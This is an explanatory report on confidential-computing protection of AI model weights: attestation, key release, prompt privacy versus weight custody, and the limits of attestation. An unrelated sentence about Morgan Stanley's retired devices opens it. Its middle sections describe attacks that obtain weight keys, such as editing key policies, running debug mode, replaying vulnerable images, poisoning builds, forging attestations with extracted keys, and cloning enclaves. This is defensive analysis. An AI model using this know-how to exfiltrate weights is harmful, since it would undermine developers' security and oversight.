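The bank supervisor also criticised Morgan Stanley for not keeping an adequate inventory of the customer data on the retired devices. A company has to make such an inventory before the devices are collected, because it can't work out from the returned drives which of the missing ones held sensitive data.

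## How an inference server proves itself and receives the weights

An inference server can't use encrypted weights until it receives the key. With key release, the developer's key service checks the server's attestation before sending the key.

### The protocol step by step

The inference software usually runs in a confidential virtual machine, a virtual machine whose memory is inside TEE. NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* describes how such a machine obtains a key on another organisation's servers, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic give a similar design. Combined, the steps are:

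1. The model's owner encrypts the weights with a data key and puts that key, or the wrapping key that unlocks it, in a key management service. The owner also writes a policy listing the software measurements and hardware settings it accepts.
2. The server's operator starts the virtual machine from an image that the owner has approved. As the machine loads, the platform records hashes of its firmware and software.
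3. Software inside the TEE generates a temporary pair of keys, one public and one private, and keeps the private one in protected memory. It then asks for the data key. A verifier replies with a nonce, a random number that it has never used before.
4. The processor and the GPUs return signed evidence tied to that nonce. The processor's evidence also covers the temporary public key.
5. The verifier checks that the signatures lead back to certificates it trusts, that nobody has revoked those certificates, that the nonce is the one it sent, and that the measurements and settings match the policy.
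6. The key management service encrypts the data key with the temporary public key and sends it to the virtual machine.
7. The virtual machine decrypts the weights in protected memory, passes them to the GPUs over an encrypted channel, and starts accepting queries.

The nonce stops an attacker from reusing evidence recorded earlier from a genuine server. The temporary public key protects against an attacker who passes the challenge on to a genuine server and forwards the answer to get the data key. The attacker would receive the data key in a message that only the genuine server can open.

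The exchange is quick. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) reports that producing an attestation took about a tenth of a second on an Amazon server without a GPU, and checking it took five milliseconds. The TEE slows the model somewhat. In NVIDIA's own tests of a 397-billion-parameter model on its Blackwell Ultra GPUs, confidential mode reduced output by 1 to 7.5 percent, depending on the load.

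### What each part of the evidence establishes

Jin and colleagues wanted to prove that an AI agent had run a particular safety filter, but their formal description of attestation applies to key release too. The TEE loads a program and records its measurement, m. The program can then request an attestation, σ, which contains m and a hash, d, of whatever data the program chooses. For key release, that data could be the nonce n and the temporary public key pk:

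σ = Sign(m, d), where d = Hash(n, pk)

The verifier already has n and has received pk, so it can calculate d itself and compare. Real evidence contains more fields, and they don't all describe the same moment.

| Part of the evidence | What the verifier can conclude | Machine and moment |
|---|---|---|
| Processor signature and certificates | A signing key certified by the chip maker or cloud provider produced this report | One host, at signing |
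| Firmware versions and security settings | The platform had this firmware, and debug mode was off | The same host and virtual machine, as of the report |
| Measurement | The virtual machine started with exactly this software | One virtual machine, at startup |
| Nonce | The evidence is not a recording | Between the challenge and the reply |
| Temporary public key | Software in this virtual machine asked for a reply to this key | The same virtual machine, when it requested the report |
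| GPU report | A genuine GPU had approved firmware and confidential mode switched on | One GPU, when it answered |

A server that started three weeks ago can therefore return evidence signed a second ago, but the measurement in it still describes the software the server started with. If an attacker has since taken over that software through a bug, the measurement usually stays the same. According to NVIDIA, attestation typically happens only once, at startup, so in many systems the check is never repeated.

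The measurement also omits anything that the software loads later. In the system that Jin and colleagues built, the agent is loaded after the TEE measures the filter, so they advise restricting the agent to files that can't run as programs. Model weights are also loaded after the measurement. The measurement identifies the program that loads the model, and that program has to check the weights file to confirm which model it loaded. Some older file formats for weights can contain executable code, which would run unmeasured inside the TEE.

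Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* explains that either dedicated hardware or a software-based security module signs the evidence, depending on the technology. If software signs it, the verifier has to trust whoever runs that software as well as the chip maker. Jin and colleagues say they trust Amazon's hypervisor, the program that manages virtual machines, to measure the code correctly.

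An inference server needs to provide evidence from its processor's TEE as well as its GPU. The TEE establishes trust in the GPU and manages the data that passes between the processor and GPU, so Intel considers a combined attestation of both more secure. If a model spans several servers, each server needs this attestation, and the connections between them need protection too. NVIDIA's newer systems encrypt traffic among up to eight GPUs.

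To check the GPU, a verifier relies heavily on NVIDIA, which builds a signing key into each chip during manufacture, publishes the reference values for its firmware and drivers, and reports which certificates it has revoked. NVIDIA also offers a service that compares the evidence with those values and, according to its licence terms, returns a signed pass or fail. A site without an internet connection can keep local copies of the reference values and revocation lists, but it may then accept a certificate that NVIDIA has since revoked. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) reports that the lack of public specifications made the system hard to analyse. Its researchers had to work out how the system operates from scattered documents and their own experiments.

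### Why a measurement needs audits and reproducible builds

A program that sends the weights to a stranger has a measurement just like a program that protects them. The verifier learns that a server started with a particular image, but the hash reveals nothing about what the image does. To give the measurement a meaning, somebody has to establish two things:

- The source code uses the weights only for inference and has no way to send them out.
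- The image with this measurement really came from that source code.

An audit of the source code has to cover more than the inference program, because an image also contains an operating system, a language such as Python and many code libraries, any of which could have a flaw. Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise starting from an empty image and adding only what the program needs. In the designs in NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations*, the model provider is responsible for securing the image against attack. The example deployment there disables remote login, so an administrator can't copy the weights by logging in to the TEE.

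Connecting the image to the source is hard because two people who build the same source code often get slightly different files. A compiler may record the time, or a packaging tool may store files in another order, and the measurements then differ. A reproducible build removes these differences, so anyone who follows the same steps gets an identical image and can compare its measurement with the published one. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that every stage has to be reproducible, from compiling the program to packaging the final TEE image. If any stage isn't, specialists can use analysis tools to compare the finished program with the source, or the parties can rely on an image that a third party has built and checked.

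The two companies want every party to be able to audit the source. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* is less demanding, holding that signed files, measured builds and an agreed key policy are often enough, and that source reviews and reproducible builds may be appropriate for high-assurance systems. NVIDIA's position is reasonable for a developer that is protecting its own weights and writes the image itself, since it can audit its own code. An outsider who needs assurance that the image can't leak the weights has to see the source code or rely on an auditor who has seen it.

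Some vendors are opening their software to inspection. Cohere, a Canadian AI company, plans to publish all the software that serves models in its Model Vault product, so that independent auditors can check that it doesn't log, export or leak data (Kerner 2026, *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*). Cohere aims to reassure customers about their prompts, but the same code also handles the weights.

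### OPAQUE's Weight Custody Manifest

In September 2026 OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, released the Weight Custody Manifest (WCM), a proposed open standard for key release. It is meant for customers who insist on running a valuable model on their own servers. Imran Siddique, OPAQUE's chief platform officer, describes the design in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*.

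The manifest is a file that identifies a set of weights and lists the conditions for unlocking them, including the accepted measurements and the required hardware evidence. It is signed by the model's builder and by a custodian, which runs a key service called the key broker. The broker then follows the protocol above by issuing a single-use challenge, checking the evidence, and encrypting the key to a temporary public key that the attestation covers.

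The broker also has to know in advance which manifest to apply. Otherwise a dishonest customer could write a manifest that accepts any software, sign it with its own keys, and send it along with the request. The signatures would be valid even though the signers had no authority over the model.

In Siddique's demonstration, a program creates a manifest, has both parties sign it, and fixes it at the broker. The broker releases the key for a request with the approved measurement. It refuses a second request, which simulates modified serving software, because the measurement isn't on the list. This shows that the policy check works on two inputs, but the evidence is synthetic and the key is a placeholder. OPAQUE separately reports trials on real hardware, according to Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*.

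| | OPAQUE's reported trials | Public demonstration and tests |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | An NVIDIA H100, and separate AMD and Intel confidential servers at Microsoft and Google | An ordinary computer |
| Attestation evidence | From the hardware | Synthetic |
| GPU verification | The company reports running the exchange on an H100 | None |
| Source of the result | OPAQUE's statement | Anyone can run it |
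| Result | The exchange ran; two independent builds of the software matched across 5,948 files | The broker accepted one request and refused the other; all 91 test cases passed |

Anyone can repeat the tests of the standard's logic, but the only evidence for the parts that involve a TEE is the company's own account. Help Net Security notes that the demonstration runs the broker and the protected workload in one Python process, with no boundary between them. The 91 cases are useful to a programmer writing another version of the broker, but a developer deciding whether to send its weights to a customer would need a test on the customer's actual machines. The matching builds are encouraging for anyone who wants to check the software, but they provide little evidence about the hardware.

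To deal with ageing evidence, WCM requires the server to renew its authorisation at set intervals. If the server fails to renew, it must stop serving the model and wipe its key. It also has to clear the decrypted weights from GPU memory, because wiping the key doesn't remove them. The server also needs a clock that the customer can't turn back. The Agentic AI Foundation article acknowledges that changing the state of a Python program doesn't prove that the memory is empty.

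### How keys reach the wrong program

The hardware can work as designed and still fail to protect the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe several ways this could happen, most involving the key service or the software it approves.

The simplest way around the attestation requirement is to change the policy of the key that protects the weights. Suppose an attacker takes over the administrator account of a developer that uses Amazon's cloud. The attacker finds the encrypted weights in storage, identifies their key, and edits its policy to allow decryption from an ordinary account without an attestation. The same weakness exists without an outside attacker if too many employees can edit the policy. Everyone with that permission effectively has access to the weights, so a developer that limits who may copy them would have to count these people too.

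How serious this is depends on where the key service runs.

| Location of the key service | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's account with the cloud provider that hosts the model | Often has built-in support for checking TEEs | Whoever controls the account, or the provider, can get around the policy |
| Developer's own machine | A cloud administrator can't edit the policy | The developer has to build a secure service and check attestations correctly |
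| Inside the inference TEE | The key never leaves protected memory | Hard to build, and some TEEs have no lasting storage for the key |

Pattern Labs and Anthropic conclude that RAND's SL4 and SL5 effectively require the last option. A key held only in a running TEE's memory is lost when the power fails, so the developer has the same difficulty as under RAND's irrecoverable key policy. For particularly risky models, they also suggest keeping the key service offline except when a server has to load the weights. The decryption logs would then be short enough for a person to read.

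An attacker can also start the approved software in debug mode, which removes the TEE's protection. The evidence includes this setting, but the verifier must reject any evidence that shows debug mode is on. A team might relax this check while testing and forget to restore it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that if a debug-mode TEE can decrypt the weights, somebody can probably decrypt them outside a TEE too.

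When a developer fixes a serious flaw in its inference image, it adds the corrected version's measurement to the policy. If the old measurement stays on the list, an attacker can start the old image on genuine hardware, pass every check, receive the key, and then use the flaw to take control. The image is normally not secret, so it may be easy to obtain. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this a "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave" attack ("enclave" is another word for a TEE). The developer can prevent it by deleting the old measurement, but this doesn't take back keys that the service has already released.

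An attacker who controls the build system can add malicious code to the image during the build, without needing to find a flaw. The developer then approves the resulting measurement, and the key service releases the key to the attacker's code. Comparing independent builds would reveal this if only one build machine were affected, but not if every builder had downloaded the same corrupted compiler. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a 2016 conference talk which showed that build tools for one kind of TEE were downloaded over an unencrypted connection, so anyone on the network path could have replaced them.

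Attestation does catch cruder tampering. Jin and colleagues changed a line of the measured program in ten trials and a random byte of the attestation in a hundred trials, and the verifier detected the change every time. In the cases above, except for the edited policy, the evidence would be genuine, and the verifier would have no basis for rejecting it unless its policy ruled out that software or setting.

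### What NVIDIA's threat model excludes

NVIDIA is fairly direct about the limits of its design. The protection applies to people with privileged access to the infrastructure, such as a host administrator who tries to read the virtual machine's memory, attach a debugging tool or take unencrypted weights from a disk. NVIDIA lists the following as outside its protection:

- a malicious image from the model provider
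- vulnerable inference code inside the virtual machine
- an application that logs users' data
- a compromised administrator of attestation or key release
- side channels, where an attacker infers secrets from timing or other indirect signs
- physical attack

The operator can also switch the server off or refuse to start it, since the design doesn't try to guarantee availability.

Most of the failures that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe are on this list. The edited key policy falls under the compromised administrator, and the retired image under vulnerable code. A compromised build system produces a malicious image, although the model provider may not know it. NVIDIA's exclusions therefore partly reflect a division of labour. The chip maker protects the boundary around the virtual machine, and the developer and its key service have to deal with what happens inside it and who receives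 the key.

A developer can reduce the risks from its own code and administrators, but it can do very little about flaws in the processor. Cohere's *Frequently Asked Questions About Model Vault Encrypted* lists side channels and deep physical access as remaining risks, and says they depend on how well the Intel and NVIDIA hardware works. It adds that an observer can still see the timing and size of requests and which model a customer called.

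RAND's requirements are stricter. As Pattern Labs and Anthropic summarise them, a TEE for SL4 or SL5 must protect against physical attacks. A system that relies only on NVIDIA's stated protections would not qualify.

### Physical attacks on protected memory

In the autumn of 2025, academic researchers published three attacks on processor TEEs, called Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. Each used an interposer, a small circuit board placed between the processor and a memory module. The researchers estimated that the equipment cost no more than about $1,000, but the attacker had to be able to open the server and install it.

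The attacks exploited a tradeoff in how these processors encrypt memory. For speed, the processor encrypts the same data at the same address to the same ciphertext every time. An attacker who watches the connection can see when a value repeats and work out secrets from the pattern. In some cases, an attacker could also save old ciphertext and put it back later, and the processor would accept it. This encryption therefore isn't enough when somebody can observe or alter the encrypted data while the machine runs.

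WireTap and TEE.fail not only read data but also extracted keys that processors use to sign attestations. Anyone with such a key can forge evidence for a TEE that doesn't exist, with any measurement and nonce. The signature is valid, so the verifier sends the data key to the attacker, who can then decrypt a stolen weights file on an ordinary computer. Help Net Security makes the same point about WCM, and reports that OPAQUE refers readers to the research on physical attacks rather than claiming to have solved the problem.

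Forging an attestation can also let an attacker steal weights without entering the data center. If a verifier accepts any genuine processor, the attacker can buy a server, extract its key at home, and request the weights from there. The verifier can make this much harder by accepting only specific processors that it knows are in guarded buildings. It can also reject a processor once the manufacturer revokes its certificate, but someone first has to discover that the key was stolen.

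An interposer can't easily reach memory inside the GPU package, but the CPU remains a weak point. It manages the GPU's secure channel, and in the usual design the weights pass through its memory on the way to the GPU. TEE.fail also showed that forged evidence from the CPU could undermine the attestation of NVIDIA GPUs.

Intel and AMD replied that these attacks are outside the products' threat models because they require physical access. NVIDIA said physical security could reduce the risk. Those answers are consistent with what the companies had promised, and a developer with its own guarded data centre can act on them. They are less helpful for a model on a customer's premises, where the people the TEE is supposed to keep out may have the easiest access to the memory slots.

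## Protecting users' prompts and protecting the weights

The designer of a system with a TEE chooses which secrets it protects and from whom. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri et al., 2026) compares a TEE to a black box that can conceal any or all parts of a computation. An AI company may want to hide its weights from the cloud provider that runs its model, while its users want to hide their prompts from both the AI company and the cloud provider. The same chips and the same kind of attestation can serve either purpose, so evidence that a system protects prompts is easily mistaken for evidence that it protects weights, and vice versa.

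### One technology with two aims

Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat protecting users' prompts and protecting model weights as independent aims. A system can do either or both, and each aim needs its own design because prompts and weights reach the model by different routes.

| | Protecting prompts | Protecting weights |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | Users' prompts and the model's answers | The weights and architecture |
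| Owner | The user, or the user's employer | The developer, or a company that fine-tuned the model |
| Feared party | The cloud provider and the developer | The cloud provider, or a customer who hosts the model |
| Who checks the attestation | The user's device or software | A key service that applies the developer's policy |
| Who holds the decryption key | The TEE, which generates it | The key service, which sends it to an approved TEE |
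| What the program must not output | Prompts or answers to anyone but the user, including in logs | The weights, to anyone |

To protect prompts, the TEE generates a key pair and shares the public key. Users encrypt each prompt before sending it, so outside their own devices the text is readable only inside the TEE. To protect weights, the developer encrypts an existing file, and the key service later sends the decryption key to the TEE. By then the weights have passed through a training cluster and perhaps many other machines.

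Some services protect only the weights. In one arrangement that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe, the cloud provider decrypts each prompt before passing it to the TEE. The provider can read every prompt but not the weights.

Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) sketches a system meant to protect both users' prompts and model weights. Only the inference server needs to decrypt the weights, and a small trusted program there never releases them. Prompts are harder to protect because the API server must also read them to convert them into tokens. A TEE around the inference server alone would protect the weights on that server but leave the prompts readable on the API server. Anthropic called this early research and did not commit to offering it as a product.

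### How Private Cloud Compute protects a prompt

Apple's Private Cloud Compute handles requests too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. *Private Cloud Compute*, Apple's 2024 post introducing the service, lists as its first requirement that the servers use personal data only to answer the user's request.

The user's device enforces part of this by encrypting the request with a key, then encrypting that key so that only certain servers can decrypt it. According to Apple's text on ComputerBase, a German technology site, these are the servers whose attested measurements match a software release in a public log. Researchers can download and inspect the software for each release. If Apple secretly installed a version that recorded prompts, its measurements would not be in the log, and users' devices would not send anything to servers running it. If Apple added that version to the log, researchers would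 have a chance to find the recording code.

The original service ran only on Apple's own chips. In June 2026, Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced that it would also run on Google Cloud, using NVIDIA GPUs, Intel processors and a Google security chip. Apple is keeping its own servers as well, according to InfoQ (2026). Because Apple doesn't control Google's data centres, it added several protections:

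- Apple keeps a permanent ledger of all the Google Cloud hardware in the service, to make it harder for someone to slip in a tampered machine.
- For any component that an attacker could use to steal user data, at least two independent vendors' hardware must vouch for the software. A signing key stolen from one vendor would not be enough to forge the evidence.
- A separate confidential virtual machine holds the attested keys, away from the programs that process incoming requests.

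Apple said these servers would reach the complete set of protections gradually over the summer.

In the June announcement, Apple describes all of these protections in terms of user data and does not claim that its weights are secret. Apple may still protect them. The models build on the technology behind Google's Gemini, so both companies have commercial reasons to guard the weights. But a user's device doesn't need to verify this before sending a prompt, because a second copy of the weights in an Apple office would not affect the prompt's privacy.

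Apple can also let researchers inspect its software without publishing the production weights. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes tools that let researchers run the server software on a Mac with "demonstration models", so they can check how the software treats a prompt.

### Which aims Cohere's Model Vault Encrypted covers

Cohere's Model Vault Encrypted, which was still in beta in its 2026 documentation, does something similar for businesses. The customer runs a small program, called a proxy, on its own side of the connection. Cohere's *Remote Attestation* describes an exchange much like key release, except that the customer's proxy decides whether to trust the server and then sends it a prompt instead of a key:

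1. When the server starts, its TEE generates a pair of keys, and the attestation covers the public one.
2. The proxy fetches the public key and the evidence. On AMD servers it sends a nonce and checks the processor's evidence itself, but relies on an NVIDIA service to assess the GPU. On Intel servers, Intel checks the evidence and issues a signed token that is valid for a few minutes.
3. If the result doesn't match Cohere's published policy, the proxy refuses to connect.
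4. The proxy encrypts the prompt with the attested public key and sends it through Cohere's network, which can route the message but not read it.
5. The TEE decrypts the prompt, runs the model, and encrypts the answer before returning it.

Each answer also comes with an attestation certificate, which the customer can keep as a record of the environment that produced it.

Cohere's *Security Model* sets a goal that nobody in the chain can read a customer's plaintext prompts or responses during inference. This includes the cloud provider, the company that supplied the model, and Cohere itself. The page sets no such goal for the weights.

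Cohere's *Encryption & Key Management* lists keys that encrypt the memory and keys that protect customers' traffic, but no key for the weights. A server shares the traffic keys only with other servers that have passed attestation. Cohere also protects the server's software image against changes, but this doesn't by itself keep the contents secret, since people may still be able to copy a read-only file.

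Model Vault Encrypted protects users' prompts and probably gives the weights some incidental protection. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* notes that the weights pass through GPU memory along with the prompts, so the hardware that hides prompts from the host should hide the loaded weights too. This covers only the weights in a running server. Cohere does not explain how it stores the weights file beforehand or who can read it.

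### How a customer can host weights it cannot read

NVIDIA's *Introduction* to its reference architecture starts with a conflict between protecting a developer's weights and protecting its customers' data. A developer can protect its weights by selling access over the internet, but customers then have to send their data to someone else's servers. Customers can keep their data on their own machines by running an open-weight model, but running a secret model there would require its developer to hand over the weights. NVIDIA proposes confidential computing as a way to protect both the data and the weights on the customer's machines.

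The developer encrypts the weights and builds a virtual machine image that contains the inference server and a few supporting programs. According to NVIDIA's *CVM Image and Model Lifecycle*, the encrypted weights can be inside the image, on attached storage, or on a server from which the virtual machine downloads them after starting. The customer's platform operator starts the image on approved hardware, and releasing the decryption key makes the weights readable inside the TEE. The virtual machine may create temporary readable files, but these must stay in its protected storage, and it removes them when it shuts down.

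The customer can run the machine but cannot freely change it. After a change to the kernel, a driver or the inference server, somebody has to approve the new measurements before the production keys are available again. The customer may therefore have to wait for the developer before installing an urgent security update.

NVIDIA assigns each party some powers and withholds others:

| Party | What it controls | What the design keeps from it |
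|---|---|---|
| Developer | The image, the encrypted weights and the key-release policy | The customer's infrastructure, stored data and logs |
| Customer's data owner | Who may use the model, where answers go and what the system logs | Readable weights and their keys |
| Platform operator | The physical machine, network and storage | Readable weights, their keys and the running memory |
| Key-release authority | The verifier's policy and the key service | Administration of the host, by default |

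Attestation and key release protect the weights from the customer, but the customer's data needs further protection because the developer wrote the virtual machine image that processes every prompt. Hiding the virtual machine's memory from the host does not stop a program inside it from sending prompts to the developer. To guard against this, the customer can block outgoing connections, limit logging, or insist on an independent review of the image.

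Pattern Labs and Anthropic explain that if the developer builds the image alone, the customer can't be sure it contains no code that reveals prompts. If the host builds it alone, the developer can't be sure it contains no code that reveals weights. A reproducible build addresses both concerns.

NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* points out that the operator can't trust the workload to be harmless either, a concern that neither aim addresses. A TEE makes it harder to check whether the workload is harmless, since it stops the operator from looking inside a program running on the operator's hardware.

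### Three cases

**An open-weight model in a prompt-protecting service.** According to Cohere's *Supported Models*, Model Vault Encrypted runs several model families that anyone can download, including Google's Gemma, OpenAI's GPT-OSS and Alibaba's Qwen. Suppose a hospital uses GPT-OSS there to summarise patient records. Its proxy checks the attestation, encrypts the records, and receives encrypted summaries. If everything works as Cohere describes, the hospital has strong evidence that nobody else can read the records, even though OpenAI has published the model's weights.

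The service also runs Cohere's own models and versions customised for particular customers. A customer with a customised model goes through the same checks as the hospital. The measurements may differ, but passing the checks can't by itself show that the weights are secret, since GPT-OSS passes them too.

Each model Cohere lists runs on a single GPU with 80 GB of memory, which can hold at most 160 billion parameters even at 4 bits each. The service therefore does not yet show how a design that protects prompts would handle a trillion-parameter model with secret weights, though Cohere says it is adding larger models.

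A company might run a secret frontier model in TEEs in its own data centre. Users' devices check the attestation before sending prompts, and the company's engineers cannot read the servers' memory. But the company keeps the original weights file, unencrypted, in the storage system its training team uses.

A user's device can verify everything that matters for protecting the prompt, and the company's privacy claim is true. But an engineer with access to the storage system can copy the master file of the weights without access to an inference server. Adding key release would not prevent this, because it would only keep the key from unapproved servers, and the engineer does not need one.

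This arrangement is likely. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that if a developer finishes a model outside a TEE, the weights exist there unencrypted before the developer prepares them for confidential inference. The company in the example encrypted a copy for its servers and left the unencrypted original where it was.

NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* gives two examples of systems that protect both model weights and users' data. Dell and SpaceXAI, the developer of the Grok models, use the technology to protect proprietary weights and business data on customers' premises. Deepgram, which makes speech models, does the same with the security company Fortanix for voice data in regulated industries. These are NVIDIA's descriptions of its own customers, not independent tests.

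Even if both systems work perfectly, they protect the weights only on the customer's machines. NVIDIA's *Scope* excludes training and fine-tuning from the reference architecture. The developer normally has unencrypted weights before it encrypts a copy for the customer, and may have kept them. If so, a thief might find it easier to steal the weights from the developer than from the customer's machines.

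### How a true privacy claim can mislead

Suppose the company in the second case announces that nobody, including its own staff, can read what is inside its AI servers. A reader might reason as follows:

1. Nobody can read what is inside the servers.
2. The model's weights are inside the servers.
3. Therefore nobody can read the weights.

Both premises can be true, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because copies of the weights can also exist outside the TEE. The same reasoning is much safer for a prompt, which the user's device encrypts before sending. Apart from that device, the TEE is the only place where anyone could read the prompt.

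The word "data" adds to the confusion. Cohere lists parties who "cannot access your data", meaning prompts and responses, but a reader who thinks of the weights as data too could take the list as a promise about them. A claim about the model can also seem broader than it is. NVIDIA writes in its *Conclusion* that "The model is secure", then explains that the design protects it from the infrastructure, the data owner and the platform operator, but does not list the developer's own staff.

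When attestation fails, the user's device does not send the prompt in a prompt-protecting service, and the key service does not release the key in a weight-protecting system. If a failed check would hold back only the prompt, a successful check is evidence about prompt privacy.

| Question | Private Cloud Compute on Google Cloud | Model Vault Encrypted | NVIDIA's reference architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
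| Whose secret does the claim cover? | The user's | The customer's | The developer's and the customer's |
| What does a failed check hold back? | The user's request | The customer's request | The key to the weights |
| Whom does the design aim to keep out? | Anyone with privileged access to the servers | The cloud provider, the model's supplier and Cohere | The customer and its operator from the weights, the developer from the data |
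| Does the claim cover the developer's other copies of the weights? | No | No | No |

Cohere tells customers that a court order could not compel it to hand over their prompts and responses, because the decryption keys never leave the TEE and, with its no-retention setting on, it stores nothing. It could hardly say the same about its own models' weights, since it trained the models and presumably still has copies it can read.

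## Why attestation cannot show that no other copy exists

A developer that uses key release for all its inference servers can truthfully say that every server passed a check before it received the weights. Evidence from those servers can't establish that nobody else can obtain the weights, because that also depends on copies that have never been on an inference server.

### Two different claims

- Attestation supports the claim that a particular TEE runs particular software and, if that software checks the file it loads, that the TEE holds particular weights.
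- Custody is the claim that every usable copy of those weights is under authorised control, wherever it is and whatever form it takes.

Attestation can show that a particular server is running the model inside a trusted execution environment. It cannot show that no other copy exists, because each attestation covers only the server that produced it. Attestations from a thousand servers would not rule out a copy on a single forgotten disk.

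Attestation evidence identifies a chip by its signing key, but *Proof of Cloud* (2025) points out that by default it doesn't include the machine's location. The paper proposes adding a second source of trust, controlled by the infrastructure's owner, to tie the evidence to a known data centre. Without something like this, a verifier needs other records to know which building even the attested copy is in.

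People can easily take a valid proof to show more than it does. Jin and colleagues can prove that a safety filter ran, but they warn against advertising this as proof that the AI agent is safe. In their tests, one filter recognised only 54 percent of the unsafe examples, and the proof that it ran would have been just as valid for the 46 percent it missed.

### The argument from two worlds

In two hypothetical worlds, a developer runs the same 500 inference servers, with the same chips, software and weights. In the first, these servers hold the only usable copies of the weights. In the second, an engineer copied the weights to a drive before the developer encrypted them, and the drive is now in a cupboard, unreported and unconnected to anything.

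A verifier challenges all the servers in both worlds. The evidence E depends on the state of the servers S, including their signing keys, and on the nonces n that the verifier sends:

E = f(S, n)

The drive affects neither S nor n, so the evidence is the same in both worlds. Some signature methods use random numbers, so the exact bytes can vary, but this variation doesn't depend on the drive. A verifier that accepts the evidence in the first world must therefore accept it in the second. Rejecting it would also mean rejecting the developer in the first world, who has no stray copy.

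The argument holds even if the hardware has no flaws. All the evidence is genuine and everything it establishes is true, unlike when an attacker uses a stolen signing key to make false evidence look genuine. Better chips and more frequent checks would therefore not help.

The argument relies on one premise, that classical data can be copied without changing the original. Someone who copies weights only reads them, so the original file's hash stays the same. By contrast, an inspector who regularly weighs the gold in a vault will notice a theft, because the thief has to take gold away. The premise is limited to classical data because an unknown quantum state cannot be copied perfectly, but model weights are classical.

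Copying the weights can leave traces, such as an entry in a storage system's access log. Such a log might show whether someone copied them, but it is separate evidence from attestation and helps only if the system was recording at the time. Copying would also have been much harder if the developer had confined the weights to attested hardware since initialisation, because the engineer would have had no plaintext file to copy.

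A developer could attest every computer it owns, including the training cluster and the research machines. This would cover many more of the places where copies arise, but the verifier would rely on the developer's list of computers, and the evidence doesn't show that the list is complete. A drive in a cupboard has no TEE to answer a challenge, and if it isn't on the list, the verifier won't know to ask about it.

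### What the decision to adopt attestation reveals

The two worlds may not be equally likely, and a developer's choice to use attestation could tell an outsider something about which one is real. Let C mean that an unprotected copy exists, and A that the developer adopts attestation and passes every check. Bayes' rule gives the probability of C after learning A:

P(C | A) = P(A | C) × P(C) ÷ [P(A | C) × P(C) + P(A | not C) × P(not C)]

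Suppose, for illustration, that an outsider starts with a 30 percent probability that an unprotected copy exists. If developers with and without such copies are equally likely to produce the attestation evidence, the probability remains 30 percent after the outsider sees it.

Now suppose that developers with unprotected copies are half as likely to adopt attestation, perhaps because they are less careful in general. Only the ratio matters, so the likelihoods can be 0.5 and 1:

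0.3 × 0.5 ÷ (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 1) = 0.15 ÷ 0.85 ≈ 18 percent

The table shows some other assumptions. The last column is for a more pessimistic outsider who starts at 80 percent.

| How often developers with an unprotected copy adopt attestation, compared with others | Starting from 30% | Starting from 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as often | 46% | 89% |
| Equally often | 30% | 80% |
| Half as often | 18% | 67% |
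| One-tenth as often | 4% | 29% |

The fall from 30 to 18 percent comes entirely from what adopting attestation suggests about the developer's character. The content of the attestations adds nothing, so once the outsider has accounted for the adoption, attestations from another ten thousand servers leave the figure at 18 percent. Reducing it from 30 to 1 percent would require developers with unprotected copies to be about 42 times less likely than other developers to adopt attestation. That is hard to believe when a busy company can buy the technology from its cloud provider.

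It isn't even clear that the ratio is below one. Careful developers may be more likely both to adopt attestation and to delete old copies. But a developer that places its model with several cloud providers has more reason than most to want attestation, and probably has more copies. Whatever the ratio is now, it will move towards one if customers or regulators start to require attestation, because careless developers will then adopt it too.

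### Counting identical enclaves

Attestation also does not show how many protected copies exist. A measurement identifies the software in a TEE rather than the individual TEE, so two TEEs that start from the same image have the same measurement.

Briongos, Karame and colleagues (2026), in *The Real Menace of Cloning Attacks on SGX Applications*, examine this problem in Intel SGX, a type of TEE that usually protects one program rather than a whole virtual machine. SGX prevents an operator from copying the memory of a running enclave, but lets the operator start as many enclaves from the same program as the machine has room for. An enclave can also save data to disk in encrypted, or "sealed", form. The sealing key depends on the machine and on the identity of the program or its developer, so identical enclaves on one machine can all open the same sealed file. A secret can therefore spread as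 follows:

1. The operator starts an enclave, which passes attestation and receives a secret, such as a decryption key.
2. The enclave seals the secret to disk so that it can restart without asking for it again.
3. The operator starts a second enclave from the same program, and it opens the sealed file.

The secret's owner checked one attestation and released the secret once, but two enclaves now hold it. According to Briongos and colleagues, Intel acknowledges that SGX has no way to tell the two enclaves apart.

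Cloning an inference server does not by itself let the operator read the weights, because the clone runs the same approved software. A study of 72 SGX applications found that cloning gave an attacker a meaningful advantage in 14 of them, but in none of the seven machine-learning systems. Cloning mostly hurts programs that have to keep one consistent record. For example, an attacker who can clone a password manager may get around its limit on guesses.

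A key service that limits how many servers may receive a model's key is also a program of this kind. One of the 14 vulnerable applications was a key management service. If an operator cloned a key service limited to ten releases, each clone might release ten keys.

Three of the 14 applications used a monotonic counter, a hardware counter that can only go up. The counter prevents an operator from restarting a program with an old record, because the number stored in that record no longer matches the counter. But two clones running at the same time can both start from the latest record and then diverge.

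A developer can still work out the maximum number of attested copies if its key service logs every release and nobody can clone the state of the service or the servers. Suppose the service has logged 40 key releases, and a server needs a new release each time it starts. Then at most 40 servers have received the key from the service, and there may be fewer because some may have restarted. If servers can seal the key and share it with clones, more than 40 could have it.

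Researchers have proposed several ways to detect or prevent clones:

- Gregor, Krahn and colleagues (2023), in *SinClave*, propose "singleton" enclaves, so that an attestation corresponds to one instance rather than to any enclave running the same program. This slowed their test applications by about 1 to 13 percent.
- Briongos and Soriente (2023), in *No Forking Way*, describe CloneBuster, which lets an enclave look for its own clones. Clones on the same machine use the same part of the processor's cache and push out each other's data, so each can detect the other from slower memory access. It costs at most 4 percent in performance.
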